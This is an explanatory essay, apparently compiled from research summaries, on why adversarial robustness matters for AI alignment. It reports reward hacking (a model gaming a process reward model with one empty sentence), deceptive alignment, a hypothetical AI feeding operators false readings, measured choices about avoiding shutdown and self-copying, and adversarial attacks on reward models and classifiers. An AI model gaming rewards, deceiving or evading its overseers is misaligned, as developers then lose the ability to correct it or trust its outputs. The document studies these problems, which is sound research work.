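# Why AI safety researchers treat adversarial robustness as an alignment problem, with or without attackers

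## Why would robustness to attack matter if nobody is attacking?

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a machine learning system fail even though the system handles ordinary inputs well. Researchers first described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013 and have since found them in language models, robot controllers and KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A system's adversarial robustness is how well it performs on inputs chosen to make it fail. Most work on the subject belongs to computer security, where the person choosing the inputs is a fraudster or a prankster. But some AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, think adversarial robustness would matter to them even if there were no attackers.

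The standard illustration is a photograph of a tabby cat, which Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking other people's defences, used in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* at the Vienna Alignment Workshop in July 2024. A classifier that was among the best of its day labels the photograph correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice, it labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence. Anyone who can train such a network can also find such a change, because both tasks use the same kind of calculation. To train the network, a developer calculates how its loss (a number measuring its error) varies with each internal parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker calculates how the loss varies with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it. In symbols,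 if L(x, y) is the loss on an image x whose true label is y, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) while keeping the size of δ below some limit ε.

Search can also find inputs that mislead language models, even though text can't be changed by tiny amounts. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, had one language model rewrite mathematics problems, up to twenty times each, until a second, fairly cheap model got them wrong. One problem asks for the probability of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips, given that the first two came up heads. The correct answer is 7/128, but adding the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to the end changed the model's answer to 7/32. The researchers then tried three such additions on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step, and its error rate on 225 problems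 rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The higher figure counts a problem as wrong if any one of the three additions misled the model, so the effect is more modest than the coin-flip example suggests. The cat sentence alone made no difference to R1's error rate, while a leading question about the size of the answer doubled it. Newer models still have the weakness to some degree. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a small model to write plausible but misleading hints, which cut the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points.

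Cases like these show the difference between average-case performance, which is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance, which is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. Ordinary training improves the average, which can be excellent while the worst case remains terrible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an artificial dataset on which a model erred less than once in a hundred million inputs, yet an adversary could still reliably find errors. When inputs have enough dimensions, even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every input.

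The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which the model fails, training the model on them, and repeating. In Zhang and colleagues' system, for example, a single model both writes misleading hints and solves problems in spite of them. The reward for a hint is the drop it causes in the solver's success rate, so a hint that lowers the rate from 90% to 40% earns 0.5. The method raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7 to 10 points, for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers used the artificial opponent to make the model better at reasoning, not to defend it against attackers.

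### The missing attacker

The best-known criticism of this field came from its own researchers. Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, pointed out that well over fifty papers on defences made much the same assumption, that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. They looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the attacker would need a change no human could detect, and found none. A common example in the papers on defences is a vandal who alters a stop sign so subtly that self-driving cars misread it. The vandal could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also knocks signs down, so the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues also noticed that many of the proposed defences raised the error rate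 on ordinary images, which leaves a system more exposed to someone who keeps submitting ordinary images until it gets one wrong.

The practical evidence seemed to support them. Anderson (2023) reviewed a series of contests in evading malware detectors and similar systems, which the organisers had designed to encourage algorithmic attacks. Through 2021, no purely algorithmic entry won overall, and the algorithms needed about ten times as many queries as the humans did. Vaudano's notes on a lecture by Carlini quote a slide saying that, despite several thousand papers, there had been "basically no attacks", though Carlini added that the time to worry had now come.

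As criticism of security research, this looks right. How far it applies to other work depends on why one wants robustness. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, distinguishes robustness in general, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. The stop sign example is an objection only to work that claims to provide the third. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other motives. They describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once people optimise for it, and they say that errors found by search are still errors and worth removing.

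In the Vienna talk, Carlini agrees that no one is going to turn cats into guacamole and says the image is "not a real threat". But he says it points to "something fundamental" about machine learning models, which is how easily one can make them behave arbitrarily badly. He also says that attackers are not his only worry. He thinks about adversaries because they give a good estimate of the true worst case. If someone who is trying to cause a failure cannot do it, the failure will not happen by chance either.

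That inference is only as good as the search behind it, and Carlini showed how badly a search can mislead. He tested a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The classifier scored 92% on ordinary images, and under the defence paper's own attack its score rose to nearly 100% on the images tested. When Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, accuracy fell to 5%. Even when a determined search finds a failure, nobody yet knows whether that failure would occur in ordinary use. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of how researchers justify safety benchmarks, accordingly lists the bare appeal to "corner case performance" among arguments that do little to settle whether robustness is a useful area of AI safety. Anyone who argues that robustness matters without attackers has to explain what, other than a hostile human, would lead the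 system to encounter the bad input.

### Three arguments that need no attacker

The training process can itself play the attacker's role. Developers often cannot write down what they want, so they train one network to score behaviour and then train a second network to earn high scores. The second network's training is an optimiser, a process that searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find behaviour that the scoring network overrates. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) made this argument about learned measures of human goals, of which reward models are the main example. The search requires no malice and little intelligence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, observes that the "adversary" may be just stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Such an optimiser is also not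 limited to the small changes that Gilmer and colleagues found so artificial, so *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) drops that restriction. The argument does depend on training pushing up the score, and on the search being able to reach errors that score higher than doing the job. A model that only learns to imitate recorded human behaviour is under much less of this pressure, and FAR.AI rates the risk there as low to medium, compared with high for training on a learned reward.

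Heavy use could also expose a rare failure without an attacker. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. Suppose it does so on one request in a hundred million. Testers who try a hundred thousand requests have about one chance in a thousand of seeing it happen, but over a billion requests in real use, it should happen about ten times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap between testing and deployment, and shows that developers can forecast some rare behaviours across up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. The argument applies only when even one failure would be unacceptable and nothing later would catch it, a situation that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, set out to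 study under the name high-stakes reliability. If people can notice and undo the mistake, good average performance is enough. The bad input must also have some real chance of occurring, so the argument doesn't apply to a bizarre image that only a deliberate search would find, however badly the system handles it.

The remaining argument concerns what a model has learned to pursue. Training shows only how a model behaves on the training inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda that grew out of work at OpenAI, describes a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input in use. It may have learned a goal that matches the intended one on every training example but differs from it on other inputs. In the more worrying version, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the model behaves well in training but would behave badly once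 it could get away with it. The classifier in the guacamole example makes a mistake, whereas this model would be competently doing something nobody wanted. Its ordinary test scores would look like those of a good model, so researchers have to search for the inputs that reveal the problem. The argument assumes that training can produce such a model and that researchers can build a situation the model does not recognise as a test. The Alignment Research Center doubts the second assumption, because a sufficiently advanced model might keep up the pretence through extensive adversarial training. Its researchers hope instead to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding the input. They reason that a deceptive model will occasionally give itself away, while an honest one has no deception to reveal. In the experiments they reported, their methods had not yet beaten existing sampling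 techniques.

### Robust, secure and aligned

These problems are separate from jailbreaks, the prompts with which users get a model to answer questions it normally refuses. Carlini's example is a user who asks for a napalm recipe on the pretext that it used to be a bedtime story. Jailbreaks may well be dangerous, but the danger comes from the person asking, so it would mostly disappear if nobody had bad intentions. The faulty score, the one-in-a-hundred-million failure and the deceptive model would remain.

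Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent: safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that errors caused by noise on the line can be detected. A forger can alter the message and recalculate the checksum, so guarding against forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. Judged by intent, an optimiser exploiting a faulty score is a safety problem, because nobody means any harm. Yet it behaves much more like the forger than like the noise, because it keeps only the changes that pass the check, while noise occurs regardless of the check. The hazard is therefore accidental, but the tools that suit it come largely from security, which partly explains why people in the two fields misunderstand each other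 about it.

A robust system is not necessarily an aligned one. Suppose two people pay a company's bills. One is loyal but gullible, and will pay any invoice with a convincing letterhead. The other has never missed a forgery, but steers contracts to a cousin's firm. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* counts an AI system as aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". By that definition, only the gullible employee is aligned. Software can go wrong in both ways. A trading program that no rival can trick is perfectly robust, but if its designers wanted profit and told it to maximise the number of trades, it will still pursue the wrong goal.

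For the same reason, making the finished system harder to fool is not these researchers' main goal. In its essay, FAR.AI accepts that an aligned but exploitable system would not necessarily be dangerous, and is more concerned about the systems that developers use to train and check it. Those systems have to withstand deception, as the audit does at the company with the two bookkeepers.

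## Can an AI system in training play the part of the attacker?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, discusses adversarial robustness in its sections on robustness and alignment. The robustness section is about human attackers. If a company uses a neural network to detect intruders or malware, anyone who learns to evade the network makes it useless. The alignment section is about proxies, the measurable stand-ins that developers use for what they really want. Even with no attacker involved, an optimiser can drive up a proxy without delivering what the developers want. For instance, a program playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The paper concludes that systems encoding proxies must become more robust to optimisers, "which is to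 say they must become more adversarially robust".

Hendrycks and his co-authors call what happened in the boat race proxy gaming. It is more commonly called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a measure without doing what the measure was for. A programmer can't find the loopholes in a reward model by reading it, as they could with the scoring rules of a boat game, because a reward model is a neural network trained to predict human judgements. Its loopholes are much like the adversarial examples that fool an image classifier. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend testing reward models regularly for flaws that another network could exploit.

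### How picking the best answer selects for mistakes

The score r(x) that a reward model gives an answer x is the answer's true value v(x) plus the reward model's error e(x). On a typical answer e is small, so the score is a good guide to the true value. But an optimiser picks answers with high r, and r can be high either because the answer is good or because e is large. The more answers the optimiser compares, the more it favours answers with large errors.

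Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 possible answers to a question. It is right about 9,999 of them, and the best of those scores 8. The remaining answer is worthless but scores 12 because of a quirk in the network. A test on one randomly chosen answer has a 0.01% chance of finding the flaw, so the tester will probably conclude that the reward model works. But a search that takes the highest score of all 10,000 will pick the worthless answer every time, which makes the reward model useless for that search. The same model is still fine for a light search. If a search draws n different answers at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, it picks the worthless answer with probability n/10,000, which is 1% for 100 draws and 50% for 5,000.

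The size of the error matters as well as its rarity. If the worthless answer had scored 7, the best good answer would have beaten it and the flaw would have done no harm. Underrating a good answer also does fairly little harm, since the search can usually find another nearly as good.

Selecting for high scores doesn't always end badly. Suppose value and error vary independently and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ²ᵥ and σ²ₑ. Then the expected error in an answer that scores s is s × σ²ₑ/(σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ). If the error's variance is a quarter of the value's, about a fifth of a high score is error, so raising the score still improves the answers. Selection causes trouble when a few errors are far larger than any real difference between answers. Adversarial examples like the guacamole cat are a reason to expect such errors from neural networks.

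In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training on a reward model, the model in training writes some answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process doesn't check every possible answer, so if the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 and similar answers don't score unusually well, training may never reach it. But if a slightly padded answer scores slightly better than a plain one, training will move towards more and more padding, until the model is writing answers that no random test of the reward model would have included.

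### From reward models to other helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* extends the argument to helper systems, FAR.AI's term for any AI systems that developers use to train or check the main one. FAR.AI subjectively rated five families of alignment methods on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
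|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for them) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

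In both methods with a high overall risk, the helper's verdict is the training signal, so training directly rewards whatever fools the helper. Imitation largely avoids this, but it is limited to roughly human performance. A model that consults copies of itself is rated high for ability because it is well placed to identify its own weak spots. It also has an incentive to avoid questions that its copies would get wrong, although one bad answer could still corrupt every later answer that relies on it.

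FAR.AI's essay points out that auditing tools come under some optimization pressure even when nobody trains directly on their results. A company that has spent a fortune on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit. The developers will adjust the training and try again, and each retry is another chance to produce a model that passes without being any better. Something similar has happened with adversarial training. FAR.AI cites 2017 experiments by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, in which networks trained against small changes to their inputs resisted the usual attacks but still failed on adversarial examples made using a different network.

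FAR.AI does not expect a fooled helper to cause a catastrophe by itself. It worries mainly that training against a fooled helper will produce a capable main system with the wrong goals. How harmful those goals are depends largely on which mistakes the helper makes. In one of the essay's examples, a reward model for a driverless car gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs, and minus 10 for crashing. The car will waste its passengers' time if it encounters those stickers, but the reward still strongly discourages crashing. If the main system is aligned but exploitable, FAR.AI worries mostly that it might be unable to keep hostile systems in check, and worries less if the system can repair its own weaknesses.

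### What ordinary training finds

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would find a reward model's flaws without anyone intending it to. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The only reward was the process reward model's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers also tracked how many problems the language model got right, but did not use this in training.

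With a reward model from the Skywork series, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3 or 4%. With one from the Qwen series, the score reached 1.0 within the first hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the model was doing no mathematics and answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen reward model is designed to locate the first wrong step, and it gives each solution the score of its worst step. A solution with no mathematics in it therefore has no wrong steps to lower its score.

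It is less obvious what the Skywork reward model was rewarding, so the researchers had the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain had come from phrasing. The rest can hardly have come from sound mathematics, given how few of the training problems the model could solve.

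An earlier test in the same study had not revealed this. The researchers reworded ordinary solutions, found that the scores usually changed by less than 0.1, and concluded that style had little effect on the reward models. That test used a larger Skywork model than the training run did, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the argument about optimisers predicts this difference, because the ordinary solutions were a fair sample of typical inputs, while training selected for phrasing that the reward model overrated.

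Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the reward models on purpose. They used the reward model's gradients to find strings of up to a hundred tokens (words or word fragments) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings consisted largely of formatting marks and connectives such as "therefore". The attack raised the larger Skywork model's scores much less, and the Qwen model's average score on the new solutions fell slightly.

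The reward model that best withstood a deliberate attack collapsed within a hundred steps of ordinary training. The attack could only add words to a wrong solution, so the wrong steps remained and lowered the score, but the model in training could leave the solution out. This is a problem for certifying a reward model by attacking it first, because a search can only find flaws that its permitted changes expose.

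The training runs are limited evidence. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of these problems, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them. A stronger model could have earned some of its reward by getting better at mathematics, but these runs can't show whether it would have. Competition problems also have known answers that developers can check directly, and the researchers recommend combining process rewards with checks of the final result. The runs do establish that reinforcement learning can exploit the network using only its scores, without an attacker's intent or access to the network's internals.

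Older evidence comes from more ordinary tasks. FAR.AI's essay mentions reward models for language models that gave high scores to gibberish, even after developers had repeatedly retrained them on new data. The usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model in training drifts away from the model it started as, which in effect limits how hard the optimiser may search. Larger reward models also help, though Tiwari and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which they delayed the decline in real quality but did not prevent it.

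### Can human feedback keep up?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that training on human feedback requires robust reward models. In the discussion beneath *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, he pointed out that developers can keep collecting human ratings during training instead of optimising against a fixed reward model. When the model in training exploits a flaw in the reward model, people rate some of the resulting bad answers poorly, and developers use those ratings to correct the reward model. Other flaws will remain, but in Greenblatt's words, "we never needed a good robust reward model which works on every input". The reward model has to be right only about the answers that the current model tends to give, and each batch of ratings makes it safe to optimise a little further. On this view, poor robustness only means that developers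 need more ratings, and Greenblatt's impression was that more powerful models learn more from each rating.

Adam Gleave, one of FAR.AI's founders, largely agreed about this plain version of the method. At worst, he thought, the model would exploit one flaw after another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But he disputed how many corrections the method would need. Suppose a reward model overrates twenty stylistic tricks, alone or in any combination. People have to make only twenty corrections if one per trick is enough, but more than a million if they have to correct each combination separately. Gleave suspected that they could have to correct flaws combination by combination, because deliberate adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, and he saw no reason why doing it by accident would work better.

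They also disagreed about whether exploitation does lasting damage, though neither had experiments to support his view. Greenblatt expects it to be mostly harmless because it takes no great intelligence, and so will show up early, and because companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave worries that once training has rewarded bad behaviour for a while, later training might not remove the behaviour and might only teach the model to hide it better. Greenblatt listed a version of this worry, that a model might learn to lie by first practising on the reward model, but he thought it unlikely to matter much.

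All of this assumes that people can recognise a bad answer. Greenblatt said from the start that the human raters have to be hard to fool, and he regards that as a separate problem. This is where Gleave stops agreeing with him. If an AI system writes something too complex for anyone to judge, human ratings can't correct the reward model, and the AI systems that help people judge it have flaws too. Greenblatt thinks his argument also applies to those systems, and Gleave suggested how it might. People could answer "I don't know" about anything they can't judge, and the systems helping them might learn to do the same with strange inputs, which is probably easier than judging them correctly. But those systems would have to recognise adversarial examples, and researchers have not solved that problem either.

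The two failures in *Reward Under Attack* fall on different sides of this line. Anyone who read a few replies from the model trained on Qwen's scores would notice that they were all the same sentence. The model trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate solutions with mistakes in them, and a rater who couldn't solve the problems might well have approved them. The experiment involved no human raters, so it can't settle the dispute, but Greenblatt's remedy would plainly have worked better in the first case.

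Gleave is not especially hopeful about making reward models robust, and would rather find training methods that need less robustness. He suggests, for example, training a model against the current reward model, having people rate the results, and then returning the model to its state before the run. Developers would correct the reward model and train again from there, so the final model would never have been rewarded for exploiting the flaws people found along the way. This method would be slower, and Gleave suggested measuring the slowdown to estimate the burden of poor robustness.

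### Agents that don't want to fool themselves

In the cases so far, one system searches and another scores what it finds. A capable agent might do both, by imagining possible plans, judging how good each would be, and acting on the one it judges best. If its judgement has flaws, this process would seem to favour plans that look better than they are because of those flaws. Some alignment researchers conclude that an agent's values must be adversarially robust, or the agent will pursue some bizarre plan that its values rank too highly.

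Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who worked together on a theory of how values form in people and neural networks, think this gets the relation between values and planning backwards. Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about whether she would judge him to be working hard. He would then have a reason to look for anything that wins her approval, and her judgement would have to withstand every trick he could think of. If she instead made him care about working hard, he would have no reason to look for ways to deceive himself about it, because he would get less work done. His values would guide his search for plans rather than be its target. They could be rough and incomplete, as most people's are, and still lead him to do his homework. Turner adds that an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid searches that seem likely to mislead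 it, for the same reason that a sensible person avoids a skilled con artist.

Pope cites humans as proof that flawed values can be good enough. A sufficiently persuasive book could probably convince almost anyone of something false, but people get by because they don't go looking for that book. He argues similarly that although users have found many prompts that make ChatGPT misbehave, it doesn't try to elicit them, so people who aren't looking for such prompts seldom run into any.

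The usual reply is that a plan can be dangerous without an enemy behind it. An agent that picks the plan it rates highest out of many will tend to pick one it has overrated, whatever its motives. Turner accepts that this happens to some degree, but thinks that an agent which considers a handful of sensible plans will make only modest mistakes. In the example of the 10,000 answers, an agent that looks at five plans has a one in two thousand chance of meeting the flawed one. If it looks at five new plans on each of a thousand occasions, the chance rises to about 39%. These figures assume that the agent draws plans at random, whereas Turner's agent would stay close to plans it understood and avoid those it had reason to distrust. Whether this is enough depends on how well the agent can predict where its own judgement fails, and its predictions will be imperfect as long as its judgement has flaws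 that matter.

Even if this account is right about a finished agent, it is less reassuring about training. Gradient descent has no values, so it cannot decide to avoid a flaw in the reward model. Turner's own proposal for an AI that cares about diamonds starts by rewarding a model for collecting them, in the hope that it will soon value diamonds and protect that value from then on. His proposal requires the reward to be right about what the model actually does while its values are still forming, though not about every conceivable plan.

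## What happened when researchers tried to build a system that never fails?

Even a reward that correctly judges everything a model does in training doesn't determine what the model will do afterwards. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano names two main drivers of alignment risk. An AI system might be so capable that people can't tell it has done something terrible until it is too late. Or it might be deceptively aligned, and turn on people after deployment or once it is too capable for anyone to correct. Redwood's project concerns deceptive alignment, though Christiano spends most of his own time on the first problem.

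Christiano proposes running the model on many simulated situations that resemble the ones in which it could seize control. If it tries something terrible, the developers learn about the danger without anyone getting hurt. They have to recognise the act as terrible, so the remedy works only if someone has also solved the problem of judging capable systems. Christiano would like AI companies to have large departments dedicated to finding inputs that trigger such behaviour, and he wants people to get good at this work before the models are dangerous.

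Redwood's practice task was to stop a language model from writing injuries into stories. Christiano admitted that the comparison with deceptive alignment is imperfect, because a model that lets an injury through does so by mistake, not because it was waiting for a chance to misbehave. He guessed that this and other differences made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundredth as useful. He warned readers that he might be biased, since he had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board.

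### The injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, define high-stakes reliability as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the ordinary task well. In their experiment, a language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury. If the estimate was above a fixed threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. The system failed whenever the classifier let an injury through.

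The researchers hired contractors to label story snippets as injurious or harmless, and trained a first classifier on 166,210 of them. Then they attacked it in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit any injury that scored below 5%.
2. GPT-3 reworded the successful snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier.
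3. Contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

The rounds produced 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training snippets. Each time, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary snippets so that no classifier had the advantage of more data.

They then set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse, at about 0.18%. The system would reject a sentence even if the classifier was 99.5% sure it was harmless. This excluded about a quarter of harmless snippets and more than half of the sentences that the story model proposed. Yet when people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The strict threshold did little harm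 to the stories because a story can nearly always continue in some other way. A system that has to give one particular answer, such as a medical diagnosis, couldn't reject half its answers so easily.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
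| Injurious snippets missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. The final version stopped most of the attacks contractors had devised against earlier versions. Most attacks that worked on the final version also worked on the earlier ones, so retraining had removed weaknesses without adding many new ones. But a contractor with the tool could still make the classifier fail in under half an hour, and it did no better on ordinary text than before. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

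Ziegler matched the two kinds of measurement to two ways a deceptive model might fail. It might wait for a clear sign that training is over, and attackers may be able to imitate that sign. If it can't tell training from deployment, it might instead misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably get through training unnoticed but would misbehave at some point during the much heavier use in deployment. To catch that, testers need to measure very low failure rates on ordinary inputs.

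Searching for failures has limits against the first strategy too. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled number calculated from the text) begins with 80 zeros in binary. Redwood's tool worked by showing contractors which changes brought them closer to a failure, which wouldn't help here because no change to the input would bring them measurably closer to such a hash.

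### What two misses can show

To test the classifier on ordinary text, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injury, of which 2,447 were injurious. The classifier missed two, a rate of about 20 per million snippets. If each snippet has the same independent probability of failure p, the chance of no failures in n snippets is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). At 20 per million, a test of 100,000 snippets should produce two failures on average, but the chance of it producing none is e⁻², about 14%. A team that got that result might conclude that its classifier never fails.

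Two events are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 72 per million. If adversarial training had halved or doubled the failure rate, this test would probably not have detected the change. The classifier from the first round of attacks missed three injuries instead of two, which is no evidence that it was worse.

Confirming lower failure rates soon becomes impractical. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million, the researchers would have needed about three million snippets without a miss. In the test, two people labelled every snippet and a third settled disagreements. At one failure per million, the labellers' mistakes would probably outnumber the classifier's.

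### Redwood's second thoughts

Ziegler, posting as dmz, published a franker account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Ziegler wrote that the tone of their first blog post had been too positive, and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished.

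By then Nate Thomas, one of the paper's co-authors, had used the rewriting tool to produce a much worse failure, which took him about 40 minutes to find. In it, a man kneeling among flowers with the woman he loves shouts something about patrol vehicles, and then "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass even the very cautious threshold.

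The contractors had found nothing so blatant because Redwood had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, which is easiest to do by making the injury barely noticeable. In one typical example, a character only hints that somebody slit a throat the day before. The classifier therefore had few flagrant failures to learn from. Redwood also retrained it only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks.

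Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries. It hadn't learned the attacks well either. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, most of which were injurious. Much of the system's reliability came from the low threshold, which Redwood could have used without adversarial training.

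In the reassessment, Ziegler also questions how relevant the task was to alignment. The classifier often missed an injury because it didn't understand the sentence, a mistake that a model trying its best could also make. A larger model would have missed fewer injuries, but using one would have taught the team little about getting a model to try. Ziegler would have preferred a task in which causing the catastrophe takes skill, as it would for an AI system to hack into its own data centre and feed the operators false readings. Redwood could have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the story model itself to avoid writing them. A model too weak to write such descriptions would then almost never fail, and any model able to write them should also be able to learn to avoid them.

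Ziegler considers this a core reason for optimism, since a capable system can avoid such a catastrophe by not causing it. But its goals must also lead it to avoid the catastrophe in situations that never came up in training, and deceptive alignment raises the question of whether they will.

Quintin Pope replied that GPT-3, a much larger model, could catch the exploding eyes. It gave the wrong answer when he asked directly whether the passage contained violence or injury, but found the injury when he had it go through the text step by step. Thomas was not surprised that a different model got the example right, because he had built the example to fool Redwood's classifier. He thought the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope answered that the example had fooled GPT-3 too until it reasoned step by step, so the reasoning seemed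 to help. He agreed that attacking the reasoning version would be interesting.

Thomas is right that one model's old failures are a poor test of another model. Reasoning may well make failures rarer or harder to find, but people have found new ones in models that reason step by step, using the cat sentence and similar additions.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Redwood could count failures only after they happened. In 2025, Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability p that each query would cause one. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal, but repeated sampling will show a probability of about 0.1%. The researchers took the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Near the top of the range, −log(−log p) tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They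 extended this line to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment would be to cause a failure.

In tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-case risk across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also tried the method on misaligned choices that no user was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for ordinary jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had yet made the misaligned choice the more likely one.

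These forecasts assume that deployment queries resemble test queries. A model that misbehaves only after a sign of deployment breaks that assumption, because its probability of misbehaving could be negligible on every test query and then jump when that sign appears.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing needs. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives some harmful answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the samples, where h(x) is 1 for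 a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer x. The method works well only if the altered model often gives the same harmful answers that the original gives rarely, and if the AI system judging the answers can recognise harm.

Their results also show that a low estimate can depend heavily on how a question is worded. One small Llama model had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The researchers had another model reword the question 25 times, without trying to trick the Llama model, and the chance for the worst rewording was 28%. These were harmful requests, so they are closer to misuse than to Redwood's problem. But anyone who certifies a model on one phrasing of a question should expect it to behave differently on others.

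Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even near-perfect alignment may not be enough, because rare failures add up with use, a system that copies itself could spread a single failure widely, and competition may favour systems that drift away from their intended behaviour. Keeping the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1% would require a failure rate under one in a hundred billion, about two million times lower than the rate measured in Redwood's test.

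Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures can still accumulate and spread. Whether they do depends on how often failures occur and what happens after each one.

### Training that hides the problem

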